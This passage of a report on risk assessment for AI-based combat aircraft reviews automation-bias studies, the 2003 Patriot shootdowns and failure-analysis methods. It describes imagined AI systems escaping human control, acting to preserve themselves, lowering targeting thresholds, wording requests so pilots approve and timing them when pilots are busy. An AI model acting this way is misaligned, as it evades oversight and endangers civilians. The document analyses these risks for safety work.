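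*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used AI advice in a simulated military decision. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. After AI advice, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. This pattern fits the idea that people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

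That survey is dated, since it took place in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Switching is also a poor measure of error when some of the advice is right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. After wrong AI advice, cadets had an estimated 8.3% probability of switching to a wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also did better during practice, with 77% correct against 52%, but the gap in switching remained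 after the researchers allowed for this. It may come from military training, West Point's teaching about AI, or the kind of person who goes there. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants never had a chance to act without advice and then correct themselves.

Testers can find commission errors by planting wrong proposals in a trial, but only if the display also shows the evidence against those proposals. To find omission errors, they must include events that the software does not report, such as a launcher that it scores below its threshold.

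### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. The first was a British Tornado GR4, shot down on the night of 22–23 March, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, FlightGlobal reported. In a third incident, a Patriot system targeted an American F-16, which then fired on the system's radar.

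The official findings come from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense and has published only a summary of its report. Patriot did well at its job in the war, which was to stop ballistic missiles. But in the two shootdowns, it classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received so little information from other air-defence systems that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

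The board also criticised how people and software shared the work. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software mistook only one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms, compared with nine for real missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm would then be wrong more than half the time.

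The operators also had little to check the software against. According to a press account of the Royal Air Force inquiry, archived in the AI Incident Database, the crew that shot down the Tornado was inexperienced and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, which might have known about friendly aircraft nearby. The Tornado's identification system had also failed.

Automation bias is an incomplete explanation for this. The board warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, and operators who trusted the software were doing what the Army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior officers write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing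 at the Pentagon, also blamed the rules. He observed that "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British", and said that a system unable to tell aircraft from missiles needed much more restrictive rules for firing.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That helps most if they also get independent evidence, because an isolated crew with no working identification system can do little except hesitate. Hesitating would have saved the Tornado, but it would not protect a crew from a real missile. A trial in which half the contacts are hostile would not expose this weakness. The assessor has to use friendly and hostile contacts in realistic proportions, even if hours pass with nothing the crew should fire at.

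### Complacency

Complacency here means checking a machine less often than its reliability justifies. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer, manage fuel and watch an automated engine monitor that sometimes missed faults. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between about 56% and 88% for others. Participants whose monitor had constant reliability overlooked far more of the faults it missed. When watching the engines was their only task, people caught nearly all of the faults it missed. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern in automation bias, where people made more errors when the accuracy of the advice was constant than when it varied.

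Both conditions apply to a fighter pilot with CCAs. The pilot always has another task, and the Air Force wants software that performs consistently.

The engineer Neville Moray objected that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone who seldom checks a reliable machine may be dividing their attention sensibly, and even an ideal monitor would miss some failures while looking elsewhere. A missed failure is therefore not enough to show complacency. The assessor should decide before the trial how much checking the task requires, such as opening the image before every approval, and then use eye-tracking data or the display's log to see whether pilots did it.

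The automation's first failure after a long run of good performance is the most informative test of how well a pilot supervises it, but each pilot can take that test only once. If one pilot in ten would miss the failure, a trial with ten pilots still has a 35% chance of including nobody who misses it.

### Late takeovers and confusion about modes

A pilot who takes over from automation has to notice a problem, understand it and then act. After a long period of monitoring, the first two steps take longer because the pilot's picture of the situation is out of date. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

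Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people do worse when the automation failed. The losses were greatest when the automation chose actions as well as supplying information. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among professional operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators, so laboratory results may overstate it for experts.

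The most direct recent evidence on uncrewed aircraft comes from *Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with nine pilots of medium and large aircraft, five of them serving in the Royal Air Force. Each pilot described one occasion when they chose to intervene in automated flight and another when the system intervened or called for intervention. In three of the nine cases where pilots chose to intervene, they were dealing with a fault the system had not yet reported. Four of the nine cases initiated by the system involved failed air data sensors, the kind of fault that began the Air France accident.

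The pilots found constant monitoring tiring. Their displays often gave current values without showing a trend, and sometimes showed old data without marking it as old. Several missed being able to hear the engine or the wind over the wings, which would have helped them notice changes sooner. But the researchers asked only for events that had ended without a crash or other bad outcome, so the interviews are better evidence of how pilots cope than of how often they fail. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025), a field study of certified drone pilots in New York State, found few differences in the pilots' situation awareness as autonomy increased, but it had too few participants and too few highly autonomous flights to be conclusive.

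Some bad takeovers begin with confusion about modes. A mode is a setting that determines how the machine responds, so the same command can have different effects in different modes. One of Grindley's pilots said that automatic speed and height holds can seem to be "doing the opposite to what you asked for", which tempts the pilot to take control before working out why. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that they often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. A fighter pilot with four CCAs may have to remember four modes, and one of the aircraft may have changed mode because its radio link dropped.

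To detect mode confusion in a trial, experimenters can pause the simulation, blank the displays and ask the pilot what mode each aircraft is in and what it will do next. They should time takeovers from the failure to the first correct action, because timing the first action of any kind would give a good score to a pilot who responds quickly but wrongly.

### Too little trust, and trust in the wrong places

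In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists such distrust by operators as a hazard in missile defence, alongside faults in the AI itself.

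Kahn and colleagues also tried to measure distrust. They report that cadets rejected right advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, and conclude that West Point had not reduced cadets' aversion to algorithms. These figures are hard to believe as a measure of distrust, because if about half the advice was right, people would have rejected roughly nine in ten right recommendations. The number of trials also matches a count of every easy round in which cadets received AI advice, including rounds where the advice agreed with their first answer. The 44% therefore probably includes many trials in which cadets were already right and had nothing to change.

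Researchers describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The match has to hold case by case as well as on average. Imagine that a CCA makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and that four pilots review them:

| Pilot | Right proposals accepted (of 80) | Wrong proposals accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
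| Accepts four in five without looking | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Checks the evidence well | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Distrusts the software | 40 | 2 | 42 | 58 |

The second and third pilots both accept 80% of the proposals, the same as the software's accuracy rate, but only the third can tell right proposals from wrong ones. The second does worse than a pilot who accepts everything. An assessor who records only how often pilots agree with the software, or who asks pilots to rate their trust in it, cannot distinguish these two. Assessors therefore have to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong proposals separately.

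The last column alone also can't show which pilot is best. The distrustful pilot approves only two wrong attacks, half as many as the careful one, but rejects 40 sound proposals. Whether that is too cautious depends on what is near the targets and what the launchers will do if they survive.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. Considering how well a system has been tested is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Pilots who rely on a supplier's assurances about new software could likewise be trusting claims that are unrelated to how well it performs.

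### When the person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, humans and AI together outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but, contrary to a common assumption, did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23.

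The outcome depended on whether the human or the AI performed better alone. When the humans were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a human reduced performance compared with the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, as the Air Force intends for weapons.

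AI has improved greatly since 2023, so the unfavourable case has probably become more common. If a CCA's software became better than pilots at recognising launchers, the pilots' vetoes might make identification less accurate on average. That alone wouldn't justify removing the pilot. An average counts every error equally, but one attack on a friendly convoy may matter more than fifty missed launchers, and only a person can be held accountable for it. Still, a pilot's approval is not automatically a safeguard, and anyone who lists it as one should have evidence that it catches serious errors.

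Later work on medical diagnosis is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because their different errors cancelled out. This works best when the person and the model judge separately. A pilot who sees the label "launcher" before looking at the image no longer judges independently. The display could prompt the pilot for an identification before showing the label, which would add a few seconds for every contact.

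### Loss of skill

Skills fade without practice, and some fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control had held up fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of where they were, work out what to do next and recognise a failed instrument. A CCA supervisor would need these last three skills most, since nobody will be moving the controls by hand.

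The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight suspicious growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it, comparing unassisted procedures at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these procedures, and that the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season could account for some of the drop.

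*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate after AI was removed was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

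The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a moderate loss of skill would fit both. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a growth fell by between 11% and 47%. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Neither study followed doctors for years or examined people who had learned the job with AI from the beginning, the group Bainbridge worried about. The 2024 study of AGI-based combat aircraft lists this kind of loss as a risk, under the name enfeeblement. A one-day trial cannot detect it. An air force would have to test the same pilots without the software before and after a long deployment, and compare new pilots with those who trained before CCAs arrived.

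### Whether the usual remedies work

Designers often propose having software explain itself. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Explanations can also discourage checking. Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, describe a 2016 study of a NASA flight-planning tool in which greater transparency raised pilots' trust and reduced their need to verify its recommendations. They count this as a benefit, which it is when the recommendation is right, but pilots who check less are also less likely to catch a wrong one. An AGI that could give a fluent justification for any plan would make this worse. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output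 and verify it independently.

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the operator's condition or the situation. It might take over routine tasks when a pilot is overloaded and hand some back when the pilot is bored. Vogl and colleagues, who work on the idea for the US Army, searched ten years of aviation research and narrowed 2,555 records to 133 articles. Only 13 of those had applied adaptive automation. In one air traffic control experiment, software estimated controllers' mental workload from their brain waves and switched on automation when workload was high. Workload fell and performance improved.

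The result is promising, but the principle is likely to cause mode confusion, because the automation takes on more work just when the operator is busiest and least likely to notice the change. Before a CCA shifts tasks according to the pilot's brain waves, someone should test whether pilots under fire can say afterwards which tasks they were doing and which the automation was doing.

The evidence for training is stronger. In Hurault and colleagues' experiment, a short course helped aircrew judge drone proposals. In a 2014 lunar landing simulation that Vogl and colleagues review, people who experienced more frequent failures detected them more accurately, whatever the level of automation. Vogl and colleagues recommend including frequent failures in training, along with regular periods of manual control.

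Pilots who see a failure every ten minutes in a simulator have good reason to stay alert, but they lose that reason when real software fails once in a thousand flights. Research on complacency suggests that they would then check less, so the training has to continue throughout their service. Practising manual control is also hard to arrange. Some of the pilots Grindley and colleagues interviewed could not fly their aircraft by hand at all, and a fighter pilot cannot fly a CCA by hand either. For them, practising without automation would mean searching the images, choosing the targets and planning the routes themselves.

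## Describing a future aircraft and asking how each function could fail

Researchers need an aircraft, or at least a simulator, to test operators. No AGI-based combat aircraft or simulator for one exists yet, and there are no accident reports, manuals or experienced crews. *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, a case study of human spaceflight (Miller and Feigh, 2019), uses "envisioned world problem" to mean the difficulty of building technology for a kind of work that does not exist yet.

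Even if no records were missing, researchers could only watch pilots direct today's CCAs, and a more capable aircraft would change the pilots' work. A pilot who now assigns positions to four aircraft might later spend the flight judging plans that the aircraft propose. Researchers would learn little about how well pilots judge plans by watching them assign positions.

Researchers usually describe the future system in enough detail to analyse it, including what it is for, who and what belongs to it, and what it can do. They then turn the description into a model and look for ways the modelled system could fail. Their findings apply only to the system they described, so they have to state their assumptions clearly enough for someone else to change them later.

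### How researchers imagined MILTON

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented example, MILTON, an imagined AGI that manages road transport in one Australian state. The same eight researchers wrote three studies of AGI-based combat aircraft: *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), *Summoning the demon* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) and *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024). MILTON is therefore a good guide to how they work, but agreement between the four papers is not independent confirmation.

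The team held three online workshops. In the first, they reviewed what happens on the roads today and asked which functions an AGI could take over. In the second and third, they built a model of the future system, using their own experience of road safety research and an existing model of who controls what in Australian road transport.

The team first set MILTON's goals, which were to make the roads safer, more efficient, less damaging to the environment and economically sustainable. They then asked which people, machines and infrastructure such a system would contain. Working in this order makes it harder to simply describe an existing traffic control room with a more capable computer. The team also considered privacy, human rights, fairness and public trust, and noted possible consequences along the way for the risk assessment.

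The resulting description is specific enough for people to dispute its details. It is set in about 2050, when a government owns and controls MILTON, which has just entered service. Fully autonomous cars share the roads with semi-autonomous and ordinary ones. MILTON controls the autonomous vehicles, the electronic signs and the surveillance systems, and communicates with the public through apps, radio and the media. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

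Six of the researchers then spent two days together mapping 5 main tasks, 33 agents and 41 kinds of information. One analyst went through each link between tasks and between agents, imagining that a piece of information failed to arrive, and the others reviewed the results. This broken-links procedure yielded a list of 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents.

The number of risks depends more on how the team divided up the system than on how dangerous it would be. The analysts linked 183 of the risks to safety but only 21 to the environment and 18 to the economy. Their list of information has several items about danger on the roads, such as hazards, incidents, crash data and road conditions, but only one about the environment ("environmental data") and one about the economy ("financial data"). If they had split environmental data into noise, exhaust and wildlife,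 they would probably have counted more environmental risks without MILTON becoming any more harmful.

Some of the risks fall outside the four goals. In 73 of them MILTON handles its public relations badly, in 21 it escapes human control, and in 3 it acts to preserve itself. The control risks are not all equally well supported. It follows directly that controllers cannot check MILTON's plans if it does not send them. But the analysts also supposed that if the management team failed to send MILTON its objectives, MILTON might choose its own and escape human control to pursue them. That needs a further assumption, because a system without objectives might stop. McLean and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent will seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever its main goal. An assessor who uses this reasoning should record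 the assumption beside the risk, so that readers who reject it can see which risks to drop.

### Which assumptions have aged

The part of the study that has aged most is its date of 2050, which McLean and colleagues chose to match estimates, published in 2011 and 2016, that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. They already called AGI "imminent" in their abstract, and *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, predicts it within a decade or sooner. Changing 2050 to 2030 wouldn't help much, because a date doesn't specify what the system can do. The term "AGI" doesn't help much either, since researchers disagree about what it means, as *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out.

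It is better to replace the date with a list of abilities and the evidence for each. For a combat aircraft in December 2026, the list could begin with flying in formation and launching a missile after a pilot gives permission, which CCAs have done in tests. The next abilities might be writing a new plan when the first one fails and explaining it in plain language. General AI models can do both on the ground, but the assessor would have to assume that such a model could run on board or stay in contact with the aircraft. An aircraft's ability to change its own goals in service would be an assumption with no flight evidence. When a test provides evidence for an ability, the assessor can revisit the risks that depend on that ability.

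Today's CCAs, are a sensible starting point for the list, because any ability added beyond theirs is then easy to identify as an assumption that someone has to defend. The Air and Space Power Centre (2025), part of the Australian air force, calls today's CCAs semi-autonomous.

MILTON is also a single system with one owner, whereas in the American CCA programme one company's software can replace another's in mid-flight. A description therefore has to specify which software is flying the aircraft and who may change it. It should also specify whether the software learns during a flight, as MILTON does continually, or changes only when someone installs an update. This matters because an air force can retrain its pilots before an update, but not before they have to work with something the aircraft has just learned in flight.

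Finally, nobody outside the team checked MILTON. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that no experts were available because, as far as they knew, nobody was developing an AGI to run roads. That is no longer a good reason to leave outsiders out of an assessment of combat aircraft, because pilots and ground crews already work with CCAs. None of them has worked with an AGI-based aircraft, but they could quickly notice if a description left out a necessary task such as refuelling.

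### Five levels, from purposes to objects

The model that the MILTON team built in its workshops was an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram that comes from Work Domain Analysis. The method describes what a system is for and what it has to work with, and leaves out who does what and in what order. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, a report from Australia's defence research organisation, give the five levels these names:

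- Functional purposes are what the system is for.
- Values and priority measures are the standards by which people judge whether it is achieving those purposes.
- Purpose-related functions are what has to happen for it to achieve them.
- Object-related processes are what the equipment can do.
- Physical objects are the equipment itself, along with anything else the system uses, such as money.

Lines join each item, or node, to nodes on the levels above and below. Reading up from a node shows why it is there, and reading down shows how the system achieves it. In *Pathways to Failure*, Salmon, Lenne and colleagues drew such a hierarchy for railway level crossings with automatic warnings. The crossing has flashing lights to provide a visual warning, and the warning is there to alert road users to a train. Reading down from "alert to presence of train" leads to the lights and also to the bells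 and boom gates, which alert road users in other ways.

The hierarchy contains no drivers or signallers making choices, so an analyst can't stop at "driver error" and has to ask what the crossing offered the driver. Leaving out who acts also suits an aircraft whose division of labour is still undecided, because "identify the target" stays in the same place in the hierarchy whether a pilot or software does it.

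Naikar and colleagues set out nine steps for building the hierarchy. In the first five, analysts establish the purpose of the analysis, the project's limits, the system's boundary, the kinds of constraint on the system, and the sources of information available. They then draft the hierarchy three times and validate it. For the second draft, they can observe people at work, have them walk or talk through a task, interview them and run table-top exercises. Analysts of a future aircraft cannot observe anyone flying with it, so they rely more on interviews and table-top exercises.

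Australian defence researchers have used this kind of analysis before an aircraft arrived. They evaluated competing designs for an airborne early-warning aircraft with cognitive work analysis, the larger framework that begins with Work Domain Analysis. But they had the bidders' proposals to work from, which is much more information than anyone has for an AGI-based aircraft.

### Breaking the nodes

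Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes (WDA-BN) uses the hierarchy to identify risks. The analyst supposes that a node fails, follows its links to see what else changes, records the risk and goes on to the next node.

*Pathways to Failure* used an early form of this. Its analyst started with the function of keeping road users and trains apart, since its failure means a collision. The analyst then looked for other functions whose failure could cause that failure, and traced the links down to the equipment. Each pathway was rated low, medium or high for probability and for how critical it was. In one pathway, the railway can't afford proper maintenance and doesn't monitor the crossing, so the lights fail without anyone noticing, and a driver who gets no warning hits a train.

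According to the paper, another pathway matches a 2007 crash at Kerang, Australia, in which a lorry and a passenger train collided at a crossing and 11 passengers died. This is weak evidence that the method can predict accidents, because four of the paper's five authors had already published an analysis of the crash.

For a highly capable system, the analyst has to ask two things about each node: what follows if it fails, and what follows if the system pursues it at the expense of the others. Salmon and colleagues noted that harm can also arise when a system achieves its functions, although their example pathways all begin with something failing or missing. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON could come to see the road system as too deadly, expensive and polluting, and recommend eliminating it. That would end road deaths, and nothing in MILTON would have broken, but it would have pursued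 some of its goals at the expense of everyone who needs to travel.

### An example with eleven nodes

The following hierarchy is an illustration, not the one from the published studies of combat aircraft. It uses the mission of ensuring that no missile launcher in a valley can threaten the transport aircraft due at dawn. The transports are crewed, people live in the valley, and a fighter pilot has to approve each attack. A full hierarchy would also include the missiles, fuel, ground crew and much else.

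| Level | Node | How the system achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the transports within the laws of war | Both values below |
| Value | Complete the mission: launchers destroyed before dawn | Identify targets; get permission to attack |
| Value | Avoid harm to civilians: people killed or injured | Identify targets; get permission to attack |
| Function | Identify targets | Photograph the ground; score contacts |
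| Function | Get permission to attack | Score contacts; exchange messages |
| Process | Photograph the ground | Camera |
| Process | Score contacts | Mission software |
| Process | Exchange messages | Mission software; radio link |
| Object | Camera | |
| Object | Mission software | |
| Object | Radio link | |

Both values depend on the same two functions. The aircraft needs to identify targets both to destroy launchers and to spare lorries, so any change that helps with one may harm the other.

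The analyst now puts both questions to each node. The table gives one answer of each kind for the values, functions and processes.

| Node | If it fails | If the aircraft pursues it at the expense of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the mission | A launcher survives and fires on the transports | It proposes attacks on doubtful contacts, because a missed launcher counts against it and a destroyed lorry does not |
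| Avoid harm to civilians | An attack kills people in a lorry | It always finds some reason for doubt, and the transports arrive while a launcher is still there |
| Identify targets | It takes a launcher for a lorry | It circles for a better view until the launcher's crew notice it |
| Get permission to attack | The pilot is too busy to answer and the launcher drives away | It words each request so that the pilot is likely to agree |
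| Photograph the ground | Cloud hides a third of the valley | It sends more pictures than the pilot can look at |
| Score contacts | A software update makes the scores too high | It chooses the camera angles that give the highest scores |
| Exchange messages | An order to cancel an attack never arrives | Its frequent transmissions give away its position |

The second question usually makes no sense for objects, since a camera has nothing to pursue, but the first is still useful. If the radio link fails, the aircraft can't exchange messages and so can't get permission to attack, which both values depend on. What happens next depends on a rule that the hierarchy doesn't contain, so the analyst would need to ask the designers about it. If the aircraft may not fire without contact, a launcher may survive. If the pilot's earlier permission remains in force, the aircraft may attack after a school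 bus has stopped beside the launcher.

The same mission software scores contacts and writes the requests for permission. If it is wrong about a contact, it may give the contact a high score and repeat the mistake in the request. The pilot could then take the repeated mistake for agreement between two sources.

The conflict between the two values takes longer to trace. Suppose the valley contains 2 launchers and 40 lorries, and the software scores each contact from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 90, it proposes attacking one launcher and no lorries. At 60, it proposes attacking both launchers and three lorries. If designers measure success by launchers destroyed, an aircraft that can adjust its own threshold has a strong incentive to choose 60.

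The analyst follows the links from "score contacts" up to both functions. More contacts now count as launchers, so the pilot receives five requests instead of one, and three of the five are wrong. The analyst then follows the links up to both values. The mission is more likely to succeed, but an attack on a lorry is also more likely, because preventing one now depends on a busy pilot rejecting all three wrong requests. The entry in the risk record might read: "To destroy more launchers, the software lowers its threshold and proposes attacks on civilian vehicles, and the pilot approves at least one." The analyst also records the assumptions that the software can change the threshold and that its measure of success does not count civilians.

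An assessor who rated the probability of this failure as low, medium or high, as the level-crossing study did, would be guessing. The assessor can instead check whether the two assumptions are true. If the designers fix the threshold and the software can't change it, the failure can't happen this way, although the people who choose the threshold then face the same conflict.

### What a list of failed parts would miss

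Engineers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, which lists how each component or process could fail and what would follow. McLean and colleagues object that it considers each of these in isolation. For this aircraft, an FMEA would cover a broken camera, a software crash, a jammed radio and probably launchers that the software mislabels. It could easily miss the lowered threshold, because the camera, software and radio would all be working as designed.

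An engineer using FMEA could add "threshold too low" to the list, but 60 is too low only to someone who has civilians in mind, and is an improvement to someone thinking only about launchers. The hierarchy lists both values and shows that they depend on the same function, which gives the analyst a reason to ask whether the threshold is too low. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) similarly includes a "competence-incompetence analysis" and a separate step for how a system's properties interact.

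For combat aircraft, these conflicts may matter more than breakdowns. Salmon and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage.

FMEA is still the better tool for the camera. An engineer can look up how often similar cameras fail, work out whether a second one is worth its weight, and test the answer. Broken nodes gives no failure rates, and it can produce more risks than analysts can deal with. Eleven nodes make 55 pairs that might conflict, and a hierarchy of 100 nodes would make 4,950. They can keep the work manageable by starting with the values, where there are fewer pairs and the conflicts are more serious.

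The hierarchy also doesn't show how long each step takes. It shows that the aircraft needs the pilot's permission, but not that the software may finish its assessment in a second while the pilot needs twenty. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) builds on earlier work that represents the person and the machine as two linked loops of observing, making sense of what is observed, deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds. An assessor could use such a diagram to check whether this difference makes a risk from the hierarchy worse.

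### What the analysts don't imagine

The method can identify failures only in the nodes that someone has included in the hierarchy. *Pathways to Failure* states that analysts can find most of a system's failure pathways in advance if the hierarchy is exhaustive. Its hierarchy drew on studies of drivers on real roads, interviews with drivers and train drivers, surveys, and a workshop with designers and regulators. The MILTON team had research on today's roads and on AGI, but the researchers supplied everything about MILTON itself.

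MILTON also shows that the risks analysts find depend on what they include in their description of a system. One of its 41 kinds of information is "imagination", meaning the courses of action that MILTON simulates before it chooses one. Because imagination was on the list, the analyst had to ask what would happen if MILTON's controllers could not see it, and found that the controllers might be unable to stop a harmful plan. A team that thought of MILTON as an advanced system of traffic lights would not have listed imagination and would have missed this risk.

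The eleven-node example has a similar gap, since none of its values concerns keeping people in control. Adding one, measured by the share of attacks that a person has properly reviewed, would reveal a new conflict, because the aircraft could destroy launchers faster if the pilot reviewed less. It would also raise the opposite concern, that the pilot might have to approve so many small steps that a launcher escapes.

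Inviting people with different jobs is the most practical way to find missing nodes. The European Defence Agency's guidance on human factors for military AI lists people with a stake in an AI-equipped drone, including the operator, the operator's field support team, commanding officers, engineers, lawyers, risk assessors and civilians around the target. An assessor could ask what each person on such a list would add to the hierarchy. A lawyer might add the duty to take precautions before an attack. A ground crew might add a check on which software version is loaded, and someone who lives in the valley would know that lorries gather there before dawn on market days.

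In discussing MILTON, McLean and colleagues warn that a superior intelligence might see connections between pieces of information that human analysts cannot. Wider membership doesn't solve this problem, because an AGI-based aircraft might find ways to trade one value against another that no member had thought of. The record should therefore state the conflict between the values as well as the route by which it might cause harm. If the record mentions only the threshold, designers may fix the threshold and consider the risk closed, while the aircraft gets the same result by sending its doubtful requests when the pilot is busiest.

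## Breaking the flow of information to find risks

An abstraction hierarchy can show that an aircraft needs permission to attack, but not who gives it or how that person would learn about a school bus beside the target. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) addresses this gap by mapping how information moves between people, machines and organisations.

EAST began as a way to study work that people were already doing. In *Using an integrated methods approach to analyse the emergent properties*, Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009) combined seven existing methods to study a British Army command post during a training exercise. Analysts transcribed video and audio from the headquarters and interviewed key staff. Later researchers often skipped most of these steps and drew the networks directly.

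### Three networks

The task network contains the main activities, such as assessing a risk or flying the aircraft. When they used EAST for MILTON, McLean and colleagues linked two tasks if they would happen in sequence or together, if the result of one would influence the other, or if one depended on the other being complete.

The social network contains the agents, which can be people, machines or organisations. An arrow from one agent to another means information passes in that direction. An agent doesn't have to understand anything, so even the sea can be one if pilots judge their height by looking at the waves.

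The information network contains the items of information that the work depends on, such as altitude. *Distributed Cognition on the road* (Banks, Stanton and colleagues, 2018) explains that when analysts have transcripts, they can link items that occur in the same sentence. For example, if a pilot said that high waves made the altitude hard to judge, the analyst would link "waves" and "altitude".

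Analysts join the networks by labelling each item of information with the agents who hold it and the tasks that use it. They can then see which items should travel along each arrow in the social or task network.

### Accidents as missing information

In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, Stanton and Harvey (2017) turned EAST into a method for finding risks, called EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL). They assume that nearly all accidents happen at least partly because information does not pass between agents or tasks. One of their examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left harbour in 1987 and capsized because nobody had told the bridge that the bow doors were open. Another is the 1989 Kegworth air crash in England, in which the pilots shut down the wrong engine. An earlier EAST study, *Investigating accident causation through information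 network modelling*, traced this mistake partly to a broken link between the engine vibration indicator and the pilots.

The usual alternative is to go through a task step by step with a standard list of human errors, such as omitting a step or doing it too late. Stanton and Harvey object that such methods, like FMEA, treat tasks and equipment in isolation. The wording of a risk also affects what people do about it. If the risk is written as "pilot misjudges height", an air force may just tell its pilots to be careful. If it is written as "height information does not reach the pilot", the air force may ask why the aircraft has no instrument to measure height. Stanton and Harvey add that British military guidance told assessors to combine several methods until they had found all credible risks, but gave them no way of knowing when they had. A network has a fixed number of links, so assessors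 can at least tell when they have checked them all.

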